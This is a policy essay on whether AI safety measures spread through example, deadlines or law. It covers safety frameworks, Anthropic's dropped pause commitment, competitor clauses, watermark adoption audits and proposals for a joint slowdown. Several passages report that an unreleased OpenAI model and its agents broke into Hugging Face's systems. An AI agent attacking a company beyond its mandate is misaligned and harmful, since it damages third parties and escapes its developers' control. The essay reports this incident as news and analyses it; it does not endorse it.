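| | Who had to adopt | Could others check compliance? | Penalty for outsiders or laggards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | All countries | Mostly, through trade | Trade ban | CFCs phased out |
| Double hulls | Thousands of ships | Yes, in port | Loss of access to ports | Single hulls phased out |
| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Hardly | None in practice | Members cut emissions no faster than others |
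| INPO | A few dozen operators | Yes, through expert inspectors | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Braking pledge | 20 carmakers | Yes | Bad publicity, lower ratings | All met the target |
| DNA screening | Suppliers worldwide | Only with test orders | From 2027, loss of federally funded customers in the US | Not yet known |

In both the chemical and nuclear industries, one company's accident could harm all the others, which gave companies a reason to organise, but only the nuclear operators also faced inspections and penalties. Chemical companies feared another Bhopal and wanted a better reputation for their industry, but each could still leave the expensive safety work to the others. Fear of a disaster that would discredit every AI company may likewise lead them to organise without making any of them spend more on safety.

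Having few participants probably helped INPO and the braking pledge, but it wasn't essential, since port inspectors dealt with thousands of ships. The feature common to all four successes is that others could check compliance. Penalties mattered most where the adopter got little of the benefit. Carmakers needed only mild pressure because emergency braking helps to sell cars. But few countries would have given up CFCs before they had to just to protect people elsewhere from skin cancer.

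Six cases are too few to separate these features reliably, especially as the features tend to occur together. Companies are easier to penalise when inspectors can see what they do, and easier to inspect when there are few of them. For AI safety work that outsiders can't easily observe, the tanker case suggests requiring something an inspector can verify, such as a particular security system, even if a rule about behaviour would be cheaper to follow.

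## AI developers' safety frameworks

Under Responsible Care, chemical companies all made the same public promise, and each judged for itself whether it had kept that promise. AI developers have made similar promises in *safety frameworks*, published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. For example, a company might promise that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with protections that reliably block requests for such help.

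Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. No law required it, and no rival had agreed to follow. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time, and that rivals would copy it in a "race to the top" until such policies became industry standards or law. When a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic planned to add safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. The plan was to act alone at first and move to joint action when the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

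### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the second |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes the third |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise to publish frameworks, at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | The deadline for doing so, at the next summit in Paris |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
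| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, its law on frontier AI |
| December 2025 | New York enacts a similar law, the RAISE Act |

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had no published framework ten months after the deadline. GovAI also counted 12 companies with published frameworks a few months later.

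Companies borrowed from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), noted that two of OpenAI's new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track.

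The dates suggest that the shared deadline did more than Anthropic's example to get companies to publish safety frameworks. In the eight months after Anthropic published its framework, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the Seoul summit. Nine more companies published frameworks after the summit, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all did so in February 2025, around the deadline.

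Even OpenAI's early move may have had other causes. METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to developers. OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it made in July 2023. The British government had published its own recommendations on safety processes that autumn, and Google later cited them alongside METR, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Publishing a framework takes little effort and may improve a company's reputation, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that safeguards that cause months of delay would spread in the same way.

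### From example to law

Governments then began to require frameworks. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice, whose safety chapter calls for a framework. Meta refused to sign the Code, although it had published its own framework five months earlier, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta may have preferred a promise it could rewrite to one that regulators could enforce. However, the Code also covers copyright and other matters, so Meta's objection may have had little to do with safety.

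California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations. It took effect in January 2026, so it can't have forced any of the 12 companies to publish, though some may have expected it. The companies' frameworks probably influenced the law more than the reverse. According to GovAI, they served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

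Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Gradual uptake may therefore have made a mandate easier. But by early 2026, Karnofsky saw no government close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The laws mandated the part of the frameworks that had already spread among companies.

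A law that fines a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a document for legal purposes, separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI introduced its own in May 2026 and explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it would keep using the voluntary framework for practices that exceed legal requirements. It said it did so because the two documents define catastrophic risk differently and cover different models. Whatever the motive, this separation probably makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

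From 2025 on, both the law and the example of other developers pushed AI developers to adopt safety frameworks, and serious incidents soon added to the pressure. The eight months before the AI Seoul Summit are the closest thing to a test of example alone, and at most two developers followed the first one's example in that time.

### Carrying out the promises

Anthropic first put its more demanding safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), into effect in May 2025. They are meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

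According to Karnofsky, besides doing the research, staff had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, decide which customers to exempt, and get other companies that sell access to the model to use them too. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something like the policy. Anthropic judged the cost reasonable and says that some rivals have since introduced similar classifiers.

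OpenAI stood to lose much more in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

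OpenAI paused any work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, though it didn't classify the model as Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company stopped two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams could not continue until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

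Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring also added about 20% to computing use. If every task needs 20% more computing, the same machines do about 17% less work. A rival without such monitoring can use that capacity for research and customers.

OpenAI accepted these disadvantages of adopting early without any matching promise from its rivals. It is hard to tell how much its framework influenced that decision, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that the changes were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach. But the breach gave it strong reasons to stop and improve its security, regardless of what it had promised or what its rivals did. The delay to Astra was also fairly short. By October,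 AFP was reporting on people who had used the released model to read historical ciphers.

### How rivals' safeguards affect the promises

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the security of model weights a collective-action problem. Version 2.0 of the framework, published the same day in February 2025, adds that Google's own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

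Google removed that condition on adopting the framework in version 3.0, in September 2025, and did not restore it in version 3.1, in April 2026. But version 3.1 still lets Google take fewer precautions with a model because other developers take fewer. When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, Google may take into account that similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. In that case, it considers the added risk "likely low". It may also accept weaker security than it recommends, if that security at least matches that of comparable models.

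OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of risk, but only if it

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
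- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted OpenAI's announcement, which said the company "may adjust" its requirements. The full terms are considerably narrower than that quote suggests, but they may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework.

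Both companies rely on the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what other models already pose. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models. Two have safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and the third has safeguards that stop 50%. A malicious user who tries only the model with the weakest safeguards succeeds half the time. One of the two more careful companies could weaken its safeguards to stop only 60% of attempts without changing that user's success rate.

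However, if the user tries all three models and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success rises from 51% to 70%. The added risk is small only if most people who could get past the lowered safeguards can already get what they want from the weakest model.

The careless company may also improve later. By then, both of the others may have dropped their safeguards to 60%, with each reduction looking harmless at the time. If the careless company then raises its own safeguards to 99%, a user who picks one of their models still succeeds 40% of the time, when the figure could have been 1%.

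OpenAI's third condition limits this slide. Two companies that each had to stay more protective than the other couldn't lead each other to lower their protections, but a third company without such a rule could still lead both to drop close to its own level. Google's security rule is looser because it allows a company to match others. If every developer followed it, security could stay at whatever level it started from, much like effort in the weakest-link experiments.

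### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start, according to GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic also made a case to the US government for regulation. Otherwise, it was supposed to pause development and release until it had adequate safeguards.

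Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. It had concluded that leading by example had only partly worked. It said the policy had led it to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is roughly right for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

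The plan to use Anthropic's own thresholds to argue for joint action mostly failed. Anthropic's models came close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. They could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution but had no convincing evidence to persuade others. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

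Anthropic also expected later safeguards to be too hard for one company to implement alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic therefore split its policy in two. One part covers what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make theft of these models unlikely even by well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean RAND's Security Level 4, the second-highest of five. Anthropic had previously committed to some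 of these industry recommendations itself.

In return, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its important internal ones. It also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its industry recommendations that developers under a credible common regime would need to protect their weights only from attackers outside the regime, not from one another. The necessary security, and presumably its cost, could therefore fall as more developers joined, which strengthens the case for acting together.

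### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three conditional commitments. The table gives their terms in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A "highly capable" model is one that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
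| It has strong evidence that all competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can judge, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could introduce an equivalent at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay |

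Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are being careful too. It makes no such promise if a rival is close behind with weak or unknown safeguards. Delaying would lose it the most ground in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one, since several companies are near the front. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

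The second promise could matter in a free-rider problem, because Anthropic would give up the advantage of staying out while its rivals adopt. But the condition covers all competitors with such models, so one careless rival is enough to keep the promise from taking effect.

The promise depends on safeguards that rivals have already developed. If every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others, and all could keep their word without doing anything. Anthropic could avoid this by promising, as in an assurance contract, to act once its rivals had made matching promises, with an outside body to judge whether they had kept them.

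Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the conditions holds. Karnofsky expects the promises to do little good or harm, and regards them mainly as a statement of intentions. He thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

### The argument over the pause

Many people had thought the commitment to pause was binding, and some complained that Anthropic had let them believe this. GovAI agrees that the company failed to correct this impression. It also thinks that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A real pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have given up so much. A report in which the company calls its risks too high but carries on would attract much less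 attention.

Karnofsky defends the change on several grounds. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had passed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, so he felt constant pressure to conclude that models were less dangerous, or safeguards further along, than they were. He also says that staff worked better towards ambitious goals they could reach than towards goals nobody knew how to meet, and that a company that pauses when it can't prove its models either safe or dangerous may simply look alarmist.

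Karnofsky also rejects the assumption that rivals are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the free-rider problem, in which all would prefer joint restraint. In his view, some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to catch up. If such a company would rather race than see everyone slow down, no conditional promise will get it to slow down, and doing so would take a payment, a penalty, a law or new evidence about the danger.

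GovAI at first criticised Anthropic's change but came to view it more favourably. It doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to change its promise openly than to keep it and later break it, or to use the escape clause and play down the risk. But GovAI argues that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the company thinks the problem needs collective action. It also suggests commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

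The defence is convincing about safeguards that no company can build alone, but less so about pausing. When Anthropic changed its policy, Karnofsky did not believe that a framework would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI stopped a substantial amount of important work without waiting for its rivals. This is only a partial counterexample, since the pause was limited and followed a break-in. But the break-in provided clear evidence of danger, which Anthropic's biological tests had not. Companies may be more willing to act alone after an incident than after an ambiguous test. If so, a framework could specify what kinds of incident would lead to a pause.

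### Reaching the research threshold

The most demanding threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also reaches it if it observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, so that progress is likely to accelerate further.

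Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate would make it about 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations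 of current ones.

The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop at this point. The company must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on such models if the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It also has its own plans for this threshold, including researching much stronger security and keeping complete records of its important AI development work.

In an outside review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could hardly have worked out for themselves. But Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A rival that wanted to check Anthropic's position before making its own promise would therefore have to take much of it on trust.

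The first two promises in Appendix A also apply once the threshold is reached. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if all the competitors that are close have strong safeguards and its own fall short. The first condition would be hard to meet because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also using AI to speed up their research. The second depends on information that competitors mostly keep private. Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow all the leading developers together.

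Anthropic's announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will admit to dangerous capabilities more readily if the admission doesn't force it to stop. Under the old policy, the same announcement would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had adequate safeguards or used its escape clause. Anthropic can now continue before it reaches the level of security it recommends for every developer with such a model.

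## Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI-generated content is one of the few AI safety measures whose adoption independent researchers have counted, because anyone can download a picture from an image generator and test it for a mark. By contrast, outsiders can rarely check how well an AI company guards its weights. Marking also depends heavily on other companies, because editing software or a social media platform can make a generator's mark useless.

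### Watermarks and signed records

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a picture, software makes tiny changes to the pixels that a matching detector can find. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. With SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, the model draws several candidates for the next word. The software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number, then chooses among them in a knockout tournament that favors higher numbers. A detector with the same key can recompute the numbers and check whether their average is unusually high.

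Suppose the key assigns each word a 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model draws two candidate words and keeps the one with the higher number. If the two words differ, the chosen word's number is 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in ordinary text. If the model draws the same word twice, the key can't affect the choice. This happens often in computer code and short factual answers, where only one word may fit, so the watermark is faint there.

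A *signed record* is a note attached to a file that states where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The camera, editing program or AI generator that writes the record also signs it, so that software can detect later tampering. The main standard is published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The signature doesn't show that the content is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that some of the standard's advocates have overstated what it delivers, and points out that parts of a file can be changed without causing the check to fail.

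### A chain of adopters

Suppose someone generates a picture, retouches it and posts it online. A viewer learns of its origin from a signed record only if the generator attaches the record, the editing program keeps it, and the platform both preserves and displays it. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, the information reaches the viewer 41% of the time.

The record often gets lost. Screenshots and most ways of uploading a file remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adobe's programs preserve it, but that several other leading video editors support the standard only partly.

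A watermark in the pixels can survive on a platform that does nothing to protect it, so it needs fewer adopters than a signed record does. The two methods differ much as origin validation and path validation do in Internet routing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests combining them by having the watermark point to a stored copy of the signed record, so that software can recover the record if a platform strips it.

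Checking for a watermark usually requires the generator's key or detector. For text, each provider uses its own method and keys, and no shared detector exists, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification*. A teacher checking an essay would have to try one detector after another. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked essays, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of students who wrote their own essays would be wrongly flagged at least once.

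If real content is never marked by mistake, a mark shows that content is AI-generated, even when few generators add marks. The absence of a mark means little until nearly all generators add them.

| Share of AI pictures with a label | Chance that an unlabelled picture is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 33% | 60% |
| 67% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

Half of the possible improvement comes from labelling the last third of AI pictures.

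### What the first company to mark its output risks

Lower output quality seems to be a small part of the disadvantage of adopting watermarking early. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models whose weights anyone can download. In prose, the watermark changed the output no more than running the model again with a different random starting point. In code, it barely changed how often one model's programs passed their tests, but it lowered the other's pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%. These results may not apply exactly to commercial chatbots, because outsiders can't compare those chatbots' output with and without the watermark.

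The same experiment showed that a text watermark may achieve little. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector caught 39% of marked passages 200 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words) and less than 60% of those 400 tokens long. It did little better than chance on code.

The engineering burden of watermarking depends on the method. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) reviewed text watermarking in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* and found that some methods slow the model down or require extra computing. Providers also have to protect their keys and keep old detectors working so that people can still check older text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's own method as having a negligible effect on speed.

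Losing users may be a bigger worry. OpenAI built a text watermark but held it back. When it surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use the chatbot less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024) in *4th August 2024*. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting, including a concern, reported by TechSpot, that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

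Anthropic provided a more realistic test in August 2026, when it announced that all new Claude models would watermark their text and that users couldn't switch this off. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of cancelled subscriptions. Within a week, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a tool that claimed to remove the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Without figures for the cancellations, it is hard to say how much the announcement cost Anthropic.

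Google had already used the same basic method for two years. It had compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no difference in users' ratings. This suggests that users object less to the text itself than to the idea that somebody could trace it to AI. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* similarly says that a watermark can make the person who used AI look lazy. Some users will therefore prefer an unmarked chatbot, however good the watermark is.

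Phan and colleagues point out that if users can move to a competitor without watermarks, a provider that adds them loses quality and money, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as people checking where a text came from. For generators, this looks like the free-rider problem in version B of the ten-developer example, which a voluntary shared date can't solve. As more rivals mark their output, a generator that leaves its output unmarked becomes more attractive to users who want to hide their use of AI.

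Platforms face more of a coordination problem. Software that reads marks is more useful to a platform when more files carry them, and AI companies get more credit for marking their output when platforms display the marks.

### What the audits found

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before any legal duty to mark images applied in the EU. They made at least two images with each, including one from a prompt that asked for a deepfake, and looked for evidence of marking in the files and in the companies' documentation. They may have missed some watermarks, since not every company publishes a detector.

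Of the 50 systems studied, 19 (38%) put machine-readable marks in at least some of their pictures. Among companies that ran their own models, eight out of ten marked their output. Several of these companies also run social networks or search engines, which gives them their own reason to recognise AI content. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, which is easy to remove.

Nine systems put a visible label on their pictures, but five of these let users avoid it. Three of the five labelled only pictures made with the free version, so users could avoid the label by paying.

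Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms displayed labels. In October 2025, it reported on 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. A C2PA representative said that many platforms read the signed records but sometimes use them only internally.

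A smaller test followed in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| What the auditors tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators, 2025 | 50 systems | 38% added a machine-readable mark, and 8% always added a visible label |
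| Platforms, October 2025 | 516 posts | 33% labelled overall, and 55% on Pinterest, the best platform |
| Platforms, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 67% labelled on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Companies' own detectors, August 2026 | 13 companies | Six had a public detector, and only one of these recognised all of its company's images |

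Even at the best rate, 67%, an unlabelled picture in the example above would have a one in four chance of being AI-generated. The test also used only major companies' tools, so the rate for all AI pictures is probably lower. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials*, but we can't work out its labelling rate from that total without knowing how many it missed.

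Some of the failures arose from incompatible choices about metadata. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Meta's generator recorded a picture's AI origin in a metadata field that Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found no C2PA records on the images and videos it made with Meta's generator. Joining C2PA is therefore weak evidence that a company has adopted its standard.

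### Coordination by law

Governments have now set something close to a shared date. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA standard | Coalition founded in 2021 | Voluntary, with uneven support from platforms |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones | In force for both |
| EU code of practice on marking | Published 10 June 2026 | Voluntary, with 95 signatories to the section for AI providers |
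| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | In force for AI providers with at least 1 million monthly users |

The EU planned to apply its marking rule to all systems in August, but a July amendment gave older systems four more months, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. Anthropic said it watermarked text because of the EU law. It had no lasting way to limit the watermark by region, so it applied the watermark worldwide, and the law of one large market changed what users received everywhere.

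The grace period left newer models at a temporary disadvantage. After Anthropic's announcement, MIDiA noted that ChatGPT, which has far more users, still produced unmarked text. Such disadvantages for early adopters should shrink now that the December deadline has passed, provided regulators enforce it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a recognised way to comply. Signatories must normally use both a signed record and a watermark, though a watermark is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata. They must also offer a detector, usually free of charge. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and may face closer scrutiny, as Garina (2026)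 notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

California's law also requires detectors. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for them at 13 large companies shortly after both laws took effect, and seven appeared to have none, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

Another gap in the EU code is that it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A company can therefore comply by marking the content its AI generates and still strip the marks from content on its platform. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's law will require large platforms to look for such metadata, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it. If California enforces this, platforms could become gatekeepers like the browser makers that pushed websites to adopt encryption.

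### Models whose users can switch marking off

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that adds no mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, and found that only two marked any pictures. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking software with some of their models, but many apps built on those models did not add the watermark.

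The law has trouble reaching these users. The EU's marking duty falls on whoever offers a finished AI system, even an open-source one, but not on a developer that only publishes a model or a person who uses one at home. An early draft of the EU code suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code only encourages watermarking at the level of the model. It also requires signatories to forbid users from removing metadata marks, but developers of open-source models only have to tell users that leaving the marks in place is good practice. Marks in the weights would be only a partial solution, since Phan and colleagues report that further training or merging models can weaken them.

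Honest companies can still reach a critical mass without these users, particularly if large customers and platforms expect marks. But wider adoption won't lead forgers to follow, because it makes unmarked fakes more convincing, and so makes open-weight generators that leave no mark more useful to them. In the earlier example, a viewer could reasonably think an unlabelled picture was 60% likely to be real when a third of AI pictures had labels, and 91% likely when 90% did.

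One response is to mark genuine content too. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removing a signed record is risky for a forger only if people treat a missing record as suspicious, which requires records on genuine content as well as AI content. Doing this across the whole Internet would mean changing nearly every camera, phone and platform. But a news agency could start on its own by announcing that it signs all its photographs, much like the email senders in Ozment and Schechter's proposal.

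From January 2027, California's amendment bars websites that host models from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output. This should raise the number of open-weight systems that add marks by default, which matters because most people never change the settings. A determined forger could still remove the marking code after downloading the model.

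## Proposals for rival AI companies to slow down together

Slowing its research may harm a company more than watermarking its output, because it could lose its place in the industry rather than just some users. The slowdown may also gain the world little time. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for six months. The rival overtakes it halfway through, so the most advanced AI arrives only three months later. Companies that stop together can delay the most advanced AI by at most their lead over the fastest company that continues, unless that company's progress depends on theirs.

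Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the top American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about his proposals. One American company could therefore stop for a few months before its rivals caught up, and all of them together could stop for perhaps six months to a year before Chinese companies did. A longer pause would require China to slow down too.

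### How the proposals developed

Proposals for a joint slowdown go back at least to spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

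The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more selective scheme, coordinated pausing, in the same year. Evaluators test the strongest models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume when they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. No developer has to stop without evidence of danger, but the scheme needs tests that give clear results, and Anthropic's biological tests often didn't.

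In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

Two further proposals followed in July. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026). Two weeks later, over 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support a mechanism to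 "deliberately pace" AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the call on 12 September. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, he wrote, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
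2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of rival companies responded within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis said the direction was right and pointed to his own proposal. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but it would not reduce the danger that worried Amodei most, because the company could still use the model to build the next one.

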